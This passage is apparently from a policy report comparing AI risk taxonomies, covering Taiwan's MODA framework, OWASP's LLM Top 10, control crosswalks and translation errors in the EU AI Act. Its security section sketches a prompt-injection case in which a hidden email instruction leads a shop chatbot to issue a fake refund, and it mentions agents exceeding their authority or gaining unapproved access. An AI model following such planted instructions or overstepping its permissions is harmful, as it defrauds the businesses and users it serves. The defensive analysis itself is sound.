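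B6, the most up-to-date part of the list, covers AI agents, which plan, use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent might drift from its instructions or gain access that nobody gave it, and several agents might set each other off in a chain reaction that people can't stop in time. MIT's 7.6 covers the chain reaction along with conflict and collusion between agents, while 7.1 and 7.2 are relevant to single agents. Only 5% of the documents reviewed by Slattery and colleagues mention multi-agent risks. B6 lets regulators record in one place a failure that they would otherwise have to divide among A1, A3 and A4.

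C6 covers the use of generative AI, automated accounts and deepfakes to interfere systematically with public debate, elections and policymaking. The description applies to anyone with bad intentions, which would include a domestic party that ran fake accounts against a rival, although the term "cognitive warfare" suggests a foreign attacker. "Information sovereignty" appears only in the title, and MODA doesn't define it. C6 is narrower than MIT's 4.1 because it leaves out surveillance and automated censorship. Surveillance appears under A5, and the closest example to censorship, depriving the public of accurate public information, appears under A8.

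The March survey covered 18 of the 20 types, leaving out B6 and C6. 數發部 collected 38 usable responses from experts and agencies, who scored each type's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The ministry then multiplied the two scores. The use of AI in cyberattacks ranked first, with 19.11 out of 25. Attacks on AI systems ranked second to last, with 13.88, which supports keeping B5 and A1 separate. Intellectual property ranked last, with 13.39, but the survey was about human rights, not economic loss, so this isn't a strong argument against including it.

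MODA itself warned against reading much into the ranking, because it had little time and relied on experts instead of people directly affected by AI. It also didn't reuse the method in the July framework, which doesn't score likelihood.

### The ministry's case and its critics

MODA hasn't explained why it chose these types, but it has defended the general design. Its English page presents the framework as a common language for ministries, while MODA leaves final power and responsibility with each sector's authority. Deputy minister Hou Yi-hsiu argued more broadly in a speech in New York in September that people adopt only technology they trust, so safety helps AI spread (報新聞, *數發部侯宜秀次長於聯大周邊會議專題演講 籲理念相近夥伴共塑「AI 向善」未來*, 2026).

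*Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照* (Fngi, 2026) reports that Hou has also stressed in public that Taiwan deliberately sorts risks by kind and doesn't grade them as the EU does, though a personal blog post is a weak source for a minister's views. The claim fits the list but not the whole procedure, since step three still separates high-risk applications from the rest.

The best defence of the list's gaps is that the list has no direct effect on firms. Tseng, in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, describes a rulebook for regulators, who may respond with anything from self-discipline guidelines to licensing or new statutes. On this view, the risk types are prompts for specialists, and a transport ministry doesn't need a row on robustness to consider vehicle crashes. This is convincing for familiar dangers, but less so for regulators with little experience of AI, who most need a list.

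According to 數發部's summary, experts consulted for the March assessment argued that human-rights harms often don't come from a single technical fault. They said an organisation's choices also matter, including how it sets up a system, how it reads the results and whether its human reviewers do more than approve them. This is a reason to doubt the July list's placement of discrimination among technical design defects. If a job centre's software scores everyone fairly but its staff overrule low scores only for applicants who remind them of themselves, the discrimination comes from how the AI is used, and group B has no type for it.

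Two other critics wrote without reference to the July text. *Beyond AI-Risk-Classifications*, an abstract by 李, a legal scholar at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, proposes setting aside risk grading and starting from the practices that the EU bans. It asks which uses of AI Taiwan should prohibit, and why. MODA's framework names no prohibited uses. An authority must restrict or ban a use that leads to the harms named in Article 5 of the AI Basic Act if current technology can't control the risk. Each authority therefore has to answer 李's question for its own sector, and their answers could differ.

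In *政府AI治理應明定權責與補救程序*, a reader's opinion piece in a Taiwanese newspaper, 再米 (2026) argued in June that the government must turn the division of work between ministries into procedures that ordinary people can understand. The July framework gives officials a detailed procedure. It gives the public a reading guide and general encouragement to take part, but no way to find out which ministry is responsible for an application that falls between two.

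Fngi tries to link the list to measures that firms could take, and matches five of the types to Google Cloud security products. For A2, which covers transparency and explainability, it lists audit logs and monitoring tools. These can show who used a system and when, but not why a bank rejected a loan applicant.

The workplace is an early test of how ministries turn the types into rules. In October Hou announced that MODA and the labour ministry were assessing risks together and writing guidelines on AI at work, with publication planned for that month. 林 reports that the guidelines were to cover hiring, appraisal, monitoring and decisions about whom to dismiss. In June the labour ministry had already named its concerns as discrimination and transparency, which correspond to A7 and A2.

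Hou described the guidelines as principles without mandatory penalties for now. This is hard to reconcile with MODA's own example of a serious harm, unequal treatment in recruitment. If the labour ministry accepts that example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The ministry must then require employers or suppliers to give clear warnings, which it couldn't do through voluntary principles alone.

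## Mapping industry security lists to governance frameworks

Taiwan's framework groups security holes and attacks under a single type, A1. Engineers who defend AI systems usually work from much more detailed lists. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of ten risks. MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes the AI Controls Matrix.

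### Threats, vulnerabilities, risks and controls

These lists contain different kinds of entry, including threats and vulnerabilities. Suppose a shop's chatbot reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The threat is a fraudster who hides an instruction in an email to refund $500 for a purchase that never happened. The vulnerability that lets this work is that the chatbot can't reliably tell a customer's text from the shop's instructions and can issue refunds without approval.

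The risk combines how likely the fraud is with how much it would cost. If the shop expects three such emails to succeed each month, it expects to lose $1,500. A control could be a rule that staff must approve any refund above $50. This reduces the risk, because three successes now cost at most $150, but it leaves half of the vulnerability in place, because the fraudster can still fool the chatbot.

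OWASP's new Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026), which covers programs built on large language models, consists mostly of vulnerabilities, but some entries are other kinds of problems. "Excessive agency" is a weakness in how someone set up a system, "prompt injection" is closer to an attack, and "misinformation" is a bad output that needs no attacker. OWASP presents the list as a guide to security risks, while its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) calls the entries in its source lists vulnerabilities.

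A second OWASP list covers agentic applications, in which a model acts through tools. Its entries include agents whose goals an attacker has hijacked, failures that spread from one agent to another, and rogue agents. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, OWASP tells teams to use both lists when a model has tools, lasting memory and the power to execute actions. A team responsible for a refund chatbot with lasting memory would therefore need to use both.

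ATLAS lists attack techniques, such as hiding an instruction in an email, and groups them by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. The May 2026 release has roughly 101 techniques under 16 stages, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. ATLAS also includes mitigations, but MITRE describes these as "security concepts and classes of technologies", which are less specific than, for example, a rule about $50 refunds. Rubinlake, a consultancy, warns on its *MITRE ATLAS* page that a team still has to choose controls, test them and decide who owns them.

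The AI Controls Matrix lists 247 controls in 18 domains, including AIS-15, which addresses prompt injection. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) names five roles in the matrix, including the model's provider, the application's provider and the customer. The shop could use these roles to work out which controls it is responsible for.

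A technique exploits a vulnerability, and a control reduces the resulting risk. Neither link means "equal" or "subset of". Vejsbjerg and colleagues explain that AI Atlas Nexus, IBM's tool for linking risk lists, stores risks and controls as separate kinds of record. This at least prevents anyone from treating a control as a kind of risk.

### The OWASP list in three governance frameworks

The placements in the table below are original to this report, and neither OWASP nor any of the three governments has approved them. The labels are based on the meanings of the entries, with each governance entry read as the set of failures it is meant to prevent. Each cell shows only the closest match. The entries follow the order in *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which SC Media produced with OWASP.

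| OWASP entry, 2026 | What goes wrong | Taiwan's type | AI Verify principle | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer didn't intend | Subset of A1 | Subset of Security | Subset of Article 15 |
| 2 Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data | Subset of A1 | Subset of Security | Subset of Article 15 |
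| 3 Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | Intersects with B6 | Intersects with Human agency and oversight | Intersects with Article 14 |
| 4 Supply chain | Attackers tamper with third-party models, data or add-ons | Subset of A1 | Subset of Security | Subset of Article 15 |
| 5 Data and model poisoning | Attackers corrupt the training data or the model | Subset of A1 | Subset of Security | Subset of Article 15 |
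| 6 Unbounded consumption | Without limits on use, attackers can block the service, run up costs or copy the model | Subset of A1 | Subset of Security | Intersects with Article 15 |
| 7 Misinformation | The model gives credible output that is wrong, incomplete or misleading | Subset of A8 | Subset of Safety | Intersects with Article 15 |
| 8 Hidden context exposure | Outsiders obtain instructions meant only for the model | Subset of A1 | Subset of Security | Subset of Article 15 |
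| 9 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the index that the model uses to find documents | Subset of A1 | Subset of Security | Subset of Article 15 |
| 10 Improper output handling | Other software runs the model's output without checking it | Subset of A1 | Subset of Security | Subset of Article 15 |

Eight of the ten entries fall under A1, and the same eight fall under AI Verify's Security principle. Nine fall under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The EU column assumes that the application is high-risk. If the shop's chatbot isn't, Articles 14 (human oversight) and 15 don't apply to it.

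Some placements are debatable. Sensitive information disclosure also intersects with A5, on privacy, and a mapper who preferred A5 would leave seven entries under A1. Excessive agency only intersects with B6 because B6 covers agents that exceed their authority, while OWASP's entry covers systems that have been given too much. A shop's chatbot that is allowed to refund any amount could empty the shop's account without breaking its permissions. Unbounded consumption goes beyond Article 15 because an attacker can run up a huge bill without affecting the system's performance.

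If the ten entries are equally likely, a reader who sees only the Taiwanese type loses on average 2.4 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the entry. A reader who sees only the EU article loses about 2.9. For a security engineer, the missing information includes which part of the system to repair:

| Entry | Part of OWASP's advice, as reported |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Assume that someone will fool the model, and limit what it can do and reach |
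| Unbounded consumption | Set quotas on requests |
| Hidden context exposure | Keep passwords and other secrets out of the model's instructions |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Check a user's access rights before retrieving documents |
| Improper output handling | Check generated code before another program runs it |

These jobs may belong to five different teams. If an official marks A1 "yes" and rates existing measures as partial, the form records none of these jobs, so an engineer who receives only that form would have to repeat the security assessment.

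Less is lost when the mapping uses a lower level of the same frameworks. The text of Article 15 names data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, and AI Verify's Security principle has 14 processes that can be mapped to. A1, however, has no lower level. MODA also dropped toolchains from A1's description, so a regulator reading it no longer has a prompt to look for a tampered model from a supplier.

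The mapping also removes the ranking, which a team with limited time could use to decide where to start. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP based the ranking about 75% on practitioners' votes and about 25% on incident data. The data came from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.

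### Harms with no security entry

Mapping in the other direction loses at least as much. Fourteen of Taiwan's twenty types have no clear counterpart among the ten OWASP entries. They include lack of transparency (A2), infringement of intellectual property (A6), discrimination (A7), loss of human autonomy (B2), illegal content (B3) and all six effects on society and the environment in group C. Three of the other six (A3, A5 and B1) match only in part. No entry in the table above has AI Verify's Fairness or Explainability as its closest match.

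Bias appears in the OWASP list's descriptions, but only as a cause or consequence of other risks. For instance, prompt injection can produce biased output, and biased data can lead to misinformation. If a bank's credit model learns from past lending decisions to refuse too many minority applicants, there may be no intruder, leak or false statement to report, so the bank could fix everything on OWASP's list and still discriminate.

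A security list can reasonably leave out job quality, since a row on that topic would do little to help an engineer stop fraudulent refunds. But a firm could mislead managers or customers if it reports progress against OWASP's list as progress on "AI risk" in general.

### The mappings that security bodies publish

OWASP maps each entry on the 2026 list to other documents in an appendix. Cyber Security News names ATLAS, NIST's Generative AI Profile and the AI Controls Matrix among them, but no law. OWASP's separate crosswalk links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act.

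As of April 2026, Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* covered 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. Each file lists the controls in one framework that address each vulnerability. This supportive mapping is more informative than a link with no stated relationship, but "address" could mean anything from removing a vulnerability to slightly reducing its effects. A script checks the files' sections, links and counts, but not whether a control fits the vulnerability.

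The project also has a web page where a firm ticks the frameworks it follows and gets a coverage score, which Guilherme Junior estimates takes 60 seconds. A score based only on ticks is labelled "Self-Assessed", and the highest label requires evidence, such as test results, for at least 20 entries. Such tests can show that a chatbot resisted certain attacks, but not that a firm has met an article of the AI Act, which may also require documents, human oversight or a contract.

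GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* treats a wrong AI Act citation as a security vulnerability that people should report. The April description may contain one. It says a file on agents aligns with Articles 14, 15 and 52 of the Act, but Article 52 of the adopted Act is a procedure for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The number is probably left over from the Commission's 2021 proposal, where Article 52 contained the transparency duties that are now in Article 50.

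The Cloud Security Alliance gives more detail about the fit between documents. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports how many of the matrix's 247 controls another framework covers fully, partly or not at all:

| Other framework | Covers fully | Covers partly | Doesn't cover | Alliance's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
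| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

These figures measure coverage in only one direction. The AI Act fully covers 20% of the Alliance's controls, but a firm could adopt all 247 and still not know how many of its legal duties remain. Tripwire, a security company, wrote about an earlier version and said the Alliance planned reverse mappings to find such gaps. OWASP already has a two-way mapping between AIUC-1 and its agentic list.

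The ratings also don't show whether a framework leaves out controls deliberately or is a poor match. AIUC-1 gets the same rating as ISO/IEC 42001 despite leaving out far more controls. Bregkou explains that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of its 104 missing controls, on matters such as physical security, to other standards. Excluding those 97, it fully covers 47% of the remaining controls and misses about 5%, which makes the rating reasonable. But Bregkou also says that NIST's frameworks and the AI Act leave infrastructure security to other standards, and their ratings are lower.

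The Cloud Security Alliance invited public comments on a draft of its *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* until July 2025. The draft supplemented ISO/IEC 42001 with two general security standards, ISO 27001 and 27002. If the current version does the same, some of the strong ISO result may come from those two standards. A firm that follows only ISO/IEC 42001 would then have less in place than the table suggests.

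Secure Controls Framework labels individual links instead of whole frameworks. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), for example, labels NIST's Govern 1 as a subset of one control and as intersecting with two others. The accuracy of a label still depends on how well someone has read the controls. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a vendor's review of its own data, describes a German cloud standard's rule titled "Access to cloud customer data". The rule had been matched to controls from eight frameworks that restrict access, but it actually requires notifying customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data.

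Like AI Verify's codes, OWASP's change meaning between editions, because OWASP numbers its entries by rank. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in an early edition, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. RAND, a research organisation, uses the early meaning in a table of security controls, but prints the title beside the code, so readers can notice the change. Cyber Security News gets even the current numbers wrong for seven of the ten entries in its own table.

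National guidance uses these lists unevenly. The 2024 companion guide on securing AI systems from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency refers readers to ATLAS and OWASP. The AI Act names neither and leaves technical detail to standards. In Taiwan, a regulator who marks A1 "yes" has no official way to get from that answer to a list that an engineer could use.

### Different words for controls

Mapping one list of controls to another avoids confusing risks with remedies, but the lists may still use different terms. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a review by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 and found that each document had its own jargon. The reviewers fitted 815 of the measures into 23 classes. Two classes, "testing and auditing" and "risk management", contain 252 measures, or 30% of all those extracted.

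The "risk management" class included judging whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, applying a formal hazard analysis method, and updating the checks a firm makes before it buys generative AI. A firm that had done only the last could truthfully say that it practises risk management. The reviewers noted this danger and suggested dividing the class. They had favoured breadth over coherence when they built the taxonomy, so some of the merging comes from their choices and not from the 13 documents.

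Many of the measures were also listed without the risk they address. This makes it hard to link them to a list such as Taiwan's, because a measure against misinformation may do nothing about a model with dangerous capabilities. Most of the documents were written for developers of the most advanced systems. The reviewers found much less for firms that buy AI, such as the shop with the refund chatbot, or for the people who have to deal with it.

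The reviewers had hoped to use language models for much of the extraction, but the models missed some measures, invented others and occasionally combined several into one. The reviewers therefore went back through the documents by hand. Without that check, some distinctions would have been lost before anyone compared the documents.

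## What translation does to the wording of controls

Documents written in English already use different words for similar controls, and translation adds more differences. A practical way to compare two language versions of a control is to check whether they match on who must do what, when, and for which systems, and on what evidence is accepted. Versions that match on all of these are equivalent, even if a dictionary would translate some of their words differently.

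Suppose an English control reads "the deployer must verify the system before use", and a translation reads "the supplier must certify the system before use". A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool would need a test report under the English text, but under the translation the hospital would have no obligation and its supplier would need a certificate.

### Four Chinese words for accountability

Article 4 of Taiwan's AI Basic Act lists seven principles. The last is 問責, literally "asking about responsibility". The Act explains it in one Chinese sentence, which has no subject and calls for ensuring that corresponding responsibility is borne, including internal responsibility for governance and external responsibility to society. Article 4 addresses the government, which must therefore follow the principle when it promotes AI, but the Act doesn't identify who bears the responsibility, who may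 ask about it or what would count as a good answer.

On its English policy page, MODA translates 問責 as "accountability" and leaves out the explanatory sentence. The translation is normal, but a foreign firm could read it as imposing a duty on firms. JD Supra's *AI Watch* explains that the Act places no obligations on the private sector, though sectoral authorities may impose some later.

Other Taiwanese documents use different words for accountability. *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), a draft guide to testing AI products from the digital ministry's industry agency, uses 當責, roughly "taking on responsibility". 邱仲晃 (2025), an official at Taiwan's National Audit Office, uses 課責, "imposing responsibility", in the title of *探究運用 AI 實現智慧國家之課責制度*, a study of Dutch and EU practice. *ISO 42001* (2024), from the standards bureau's newsletter 標準資料電子報, uses 可歸責性, "attributability", to describe ISO/IEC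 42001.

| Word | Where it appears | Who must act | What they must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 問責 | AI Basic Act | The government | Ensure that someone bears corresponding responsibility | None stated |
| 當責 | Draft testing guide | Developers | Trace and explain a system's decisions, and accept the consequences | None stated; the guide's tests cover other qualities |
| 課責 | Audit official's study | Government agencies, in the Dutch example | Show auditors that an algorithm is sound | Proof that satisfies the auditors |
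| 可歸責性 | Standards newsletter | Organisations that use ISO/IEC 42001 | Set up transparent, accountable procedures | None stated |

These four uses differ in who must act and what they must do, but the choice of word explains little of the difference. The testing guide notes that 問責 is another translation of 當責, and uses 問責 when advising firms to set up accountability mechanisms. 邱 also switches to 問責 when translating UNESCO's principle of "responsibility and accountability". Using one Chinese word throughout would make the documents look more consistent, but the duties they set out would differ just as much.

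可歸責性 might also suggest legal fault to a Taiwanese lawyer who read that ISO/IEC 42001 makes a firm's procedures 可歸責. Article 17 of the AI Basic Act uses 歸責 for the conditions under which someone is liable for harm from high-risk AI. The standard, however, is about how a firm manages AI, and a firm doesn't accept liability for damage by following it.

### Safety, security and verification

The Chinese word 安全 can mean safety or security. *CNS Work Program in 2025* (2025), a bilingual list of national standards from Taiwan's Bureau of Standards, Metrology and Inspection, uses 安全性 for "safety" in a standard on household appliances that expose the skin to light. It uses the same word for "security" in a standard on industrial control systems.

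The AI Basic Act avoids some of this ambiguity by naming its fourth principle 資安與安全. 資安 is short for information security, and MODA's announcement of the Act translates the full phrase as "cybersecurity and safety". An English summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster shortens it to "safety". This omits cybersecurity, which the Act explains more fully than safety, since the text under this principle concerns protective measures against threats and attacks, along with the robustness of the system.

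The draft testing guide defines safety (安全性) as not hurting people, the environment or property when a function fails, and security (資安) as withstanding attacks and unauthorised access. Under the guide, testers use prompt injection to test security, but they often check safety on site, in a factory or on a road. If a translator rendered 安全性 as "security", the maker of a warehouse robot might submit a prompt injection test when the guide calls for a trial among moving people and shelves.

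MODA's July 2026 framework has no such definitions. It uses 安全 for both security holes in type A1 and unsafe use in type B1. People can tell from context which meaning applies, but software that matches entries by their words could link the two types only because they share this word.

The testing guide also mistranslates "verification". It recommends that firms carry out "TEVV", NIST's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation, in which verification means checking that a system meets its requirements. The guide translates the word as 認證, which its own glossary defines as formal recognition that a person or body is competent to do particular work, called accreditation in English. A developer who relied on the glossary could look for proof of a laboratory's competence and never check the model. The standards bureau uses a different word for verifying, 查證, in the title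 of a standard on environmental information.

### Sorting and ranking

The English word "classification" can mean sorting by kind (分類) or ranking by level (分級). MODA's framework has 分類 in its Chinese name, but the ministry called it the "AI Risk Classification Framework" in English when it announced that the legislature had passed the Act. MODA later switched to "taxonomy" on its page about the draft. The longer name used there also mentions assessment, so English readers can tell that the document contains a procedure as well as a list.

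The confusion is understandable because the ministry's earlier guide ranked AI products. It used four levels taken from the EU's draft AI Act, from unacceptable to low risk. A chatbot was a limited-risk product, so its maker could decide whether to have it tested. The July 2026 framework has no level for chatbots because the sectoral authority assesses each use separately.

A foreign supplier who expects a ranking may therefore look in the framework for its product's level and duties and not find them. The word "taxonomy" makes this mistake less likely, though neither word identifies who is responsible.

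### The AI Act in 24 languages

EU law exists in 24 official languages, and all the versions are equally authentic. A German firm can't dismiss the German text of the AI Act as a mere translation, and neither can a regulator. The usual words for four important ideas differ in what they suggest:

| English | German | French | Spanish | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Betreiber | déployeur | responsable del despliegue | "Betreiber" ordinarily means operator; the Spanish phrase could suggest the employee in charge of installation |
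| Human oversight | menschliche Aufsicht | contrôle humain | supervisión humana | "Contrôle" can mean checking or control |
| Safety | Sicherheit | sécurité | seguridad | All three words can also mean security |
| Accountability | Rechenschaftspflicht | responsabilité | rendición de cuentas | The French word also means responsibility or liability; the others are about giving an account |

The ambiguity of 安全 also exists in other languages. The EU versions reduce it much as Taiwan's Act does, by using a separate word for cybersecurity.

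The Act also limits what readers can infer from "contrôle humain", because Article 14 describes what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, such as notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. French and German providers must therefore enable overseers to do the same things.

Taiwan's Act also mentions human oversight, in the phrase 允許人類監督 ("allow human supervision"). The wording closely matches "menschliche Aufsicht" in the German text of the EU AI Act, but the duty is different. Article 14 of the EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The Taiwanese phrase is part of a principle for the government and sets no design requirement. A crosswalk that labelled the two "equal" because both translate as "human oversight" would be wrong about who must act and what they must do.

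When the language versions of an EU law conflict, the Court of Justice compares them and considers the law's purpose. In Stauder v City of Ulm (1969), the EU had allowed welfare recipients to buy cheap butter with a coupon. Two of the four language versions, including the German, required the coupon to show the buyer's name, while the others required only that it refer to the buyer in some way. The Court held that it couldn't read one version in isolation, and chose the less burdensome reading because it was enough to prevent misuse. In Bouchereau (1977), it held that courts must interpret diverging versions by the purpose and general scheme of the rules they belong to, so courts don't automatically adopt the majority reading.

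This gives the law one meaning, but a firm may learn that meaning only after a dispute. Until then, its staff will probably read the Act in their own language and follow that version.

### Errors in the AI Act's translations

Some language versions of the AI Act contained errors that changed the law's apparent meaning. On 17 September 2025 the Council's lawyers circulated corrections to nine language versions, under a procedure for obvious errors that gave member states eight days to comment (Council of the European Union, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, 2025). The corrections were published on 9 October, according to DIN Media's catalogue entry, *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). Corrections to the Czech version followed in March 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, 2026).

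| Version and provision | Original wording | Corrected wording | What the error affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, Article 19(1) | Users keep a system's automatic logs | Providers keep them | Party |
| Swedish, Article 3(3) | A provider may be someone who "has" an AI system and markets it | Someone who has a system developed and markets it | Party |
| German, Article 111(2) | A transitional rule covers deployers | It covers operators | Party |
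| German, Article 3(40) | Biometric categorisation includes only certain minor features of other services | It excludes those features | Systems covered |
| Slovenian, Article 17(1)(b) | Quality management covers methods for development and quality control | It covers methods for design and for checking the design | Act |
| Hungarian, Articles 3(49) and 73 | Providers report a "serious unexpected event" | They report a "serious incident" | When to act |

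The Czech error is the simplest. Suppose a software company supplies a bank with a model that scores borrowers, and both firms hold some of its logs. Article 19 requires the company to keep the logs it controls, but the Czech text gave this duty to "users", a role the Act does not define. The word is probably left over from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which called deployers "users". Deployers such as the bank already have to keep logs under Article 26, so the Czech text repeated the bank's duty and left out the company's.

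The German version of Article 111 mistranslated "operator", the Act's collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others. It used "Betreiber", its term for deployers, instead of "Akteure". The article exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. A German provider who read it literally would have thought the exemption applied only to its customers.

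The Swedish mistake probably came from the English phrase "has an AI system … developed", whose last word is easy to miss. Under the mistaken wording, a reseller that bought a finished system and marketed it under its own name met the definition of a provider. This makes little practical difference for high-risk systems, because Article 25 gives such a reseller the provider's duties anyway.

The German error in Article 3(40), a missing "nicht" (not), was potentially the most serious. The definition of a biometric categorisation system is meant to exclude features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that fits glasses to a shopper's face. Without "nicht", the definition covered the filter and excluded a stand-alone tool that sorts faces by ethnic origin. The error remained for about eight months after the Act's ban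 on certain kinds of biometric categorisation began to apply in February 2025. A court would almost certainly have rejected the literal reading because it defeats the purpose of the ban.

The Hungarian word "váratlan", meaning unexpected, could have narrowed the duty to report. Suppose the provider of a hospital triage system had predicted that the system would miss a few heart attacks. After a death, the provider could have argued that the event was expected and so did not have to be reported. This might have failed, because the definition also covered malfunctions, but the corrected text rules out that argument.

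Many of the other corrections are trivial. In French, for instance, the Council only removed a stray plural. The Council corrects the errors that someone notices, so the known errors don't show how many remain. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) may have introduced new ones when it amended the Act in July 2026, again in every official language. A firm now has to combine the original text, the corrections and the amendments in its own language.

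### How standards bodies grade their adoptions

ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), known as Guide 21-1, defines three grades for how closely a national standard follows an international one. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in October 2023.

| Grade | Meaning | Does following one standard mean following the other? |
|---|---|---|
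| Identical | Same technical content and structure, with the same wording, an identical translation or minimal editorial changes | Yes, in both directions |
| Modified | The national body has made technical changes, marked them and explained them | No |
| Not equivalent | Content and structure differ, and the body has not clearly marked the changes | No, and it does not count as an adoption |

A national body may replace "lifts" with "elevators" in a standard it adopts and still call its version identical. If it adds a test or relaxes a requirement, its version is classed as modified. This middle grade covers versions that contain less than the original, more than it, or some different requirements, which would get separate labels in a set theory mapping. Grouping them loses little information because the body must also list its changes.

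The guide is weaker on translation because it has no procedure for checking that a translation is accurate. If a body publishes only a translation and declares it identical, ISO/IEC treats a firm that complies with the original as complying with the translation too. A Chinese edition that turned "verification" into "accreditation" could still be graded "identical" if nobody noticed. Such an error would be a hidden deviation. ISO/IEC observes that hidden deviations may survive long after any reason for them has gone, while marked ones tend to disappear because people keep asking whether they are still necessary.

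The publisher of a bilingual edition can state which language prevails. If it doesn't, both versions are equally valid, as in EU law, but the guide doesn't name a court or other body to resolve conflicts between them.

In March 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the text of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, as a European standard "without any modification". Their members had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The European standard has official versions in English, French and German. A member's translation into its own language has the same status as these versions once the member has notified CEN and CENELEC of it.

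Slovenia's standards institute declares its edition identical to the European one and sells it in English, with a Slovenian title and cover. This rules out an official mistranslation of the controls, but a Slovenian firm whose staff don't work in English has to translate them itself, and the "identical" label on the cover doesn't apply to that translation.

In Taiwan, MODA's framework refers to ISO 42001 by its international number rather than a national one. According to the standards bureau's newsletter, the public can buy ISO standards through the bureau under a licence, so a Taiwanese firm can work from the English text. The bureau's list of national standards usually names the international standard behind each entry but doesn't grade how closely the entry follows it. A firm that found a Chinese edition through the list would have to check the edition itself for changes made by the bureau.

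Translation is hardly an issue for Singapore, which does its official standards work in English. The AI Verify Foundation's 2024 crosswalk uses ISO/IEC 42001's own control numbers and titles. Singaporean firms still face differences between that standard and AI Verify, but these come from the documents' content, not from translation.

### Whether definitions carry the meaning

Arguably, most of these labels don't matter, because laws and standards define their terms and a careful reader looks up the definitions. The Spanish version of the AI Act is good evidence for this. It originally called a deepfake "ultrasuplantación", which suggests impersonating someone. The Council changed the term to "ultrafalsificación", which suggests forgery, and left the definition alone. That definition already included fake images of objects, places and events, which can't be impersonated. A provider that relied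 on the definition would have had the same duties before and after the correction.

The German term for deployer, "Betreiber", also supports the argument. A German hospital that uses a diagnostic system under its own authority is a deployer by definition, whatever "Betreiber" means in ordinary German. The testing guide's two Taiwanese words for safety and security also work well because the guide defines them.

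But translators have to translate definitions too. Three of the errors in the AI Act were in Article 3, which contains the definitions, so the German definition of biometric categorisation would have misled a reader who looked it up. In the Taiwanese guide, the glossary defines 認證 clearly, which makes the mistranslation of "verification" worse. A definition protects readers only if it is translated correctly and the rest of the document uses the term in that sense.

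Many readers also never see the definitions, because crosswalks such as Microsoft's and IMDA's leave them out. A translator of such a table would have to choose between "safety" and "security", or between 問責 and 當責, without the definitions needed to decide.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act defines artificial intelligence in Article 3, but its only text on accountability is one sentence in Article 4. The Chinese sentence does not specify who must do what or what evidence is required, and no choice of English word can supply those details.

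## Adapting risk categories and tests to local conditions

Localization changes the content of a category, control or test to fit local law, institutions, languages or harms, whereas translation tries to preserve meaning. Suppose a chatbot safety test includes a request for help evading American income tax. A Malay translation would still be about American tax. Localizing the request would mean changing it to Malaysian tax, and grading the response would require knowledge of Malaysian law.

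### Losses, gains and mere changes

Scholars of politics and human rights studied local adaptation before anyone tested chatbots. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Amitav Acharya argues that local actors select foreign norms and reshape them to fit local beliefs and practices. In the 1990s, for example, Southeast Asian governments accepted regional security talks in a form that suited their habit of informal consensus, but largely rejected a proposal to discuss each other's domestic affairs openly.

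In *Vernacularization on the Ground* (2009), Peggy Levitt and Sally Engle Merry studied how local organisations in Peru, China, India and the United States adapted ideas about women's rights. The organisations gave the ideas local features while keeping part of the original, a process Levitt and Merry call vernacularization. They also describe a dilemma in which an idea that closely fits local views is easier to adopt but challenges those views less. Taiwan's risk type B3 has this problem because it covers only content that is already illegal.

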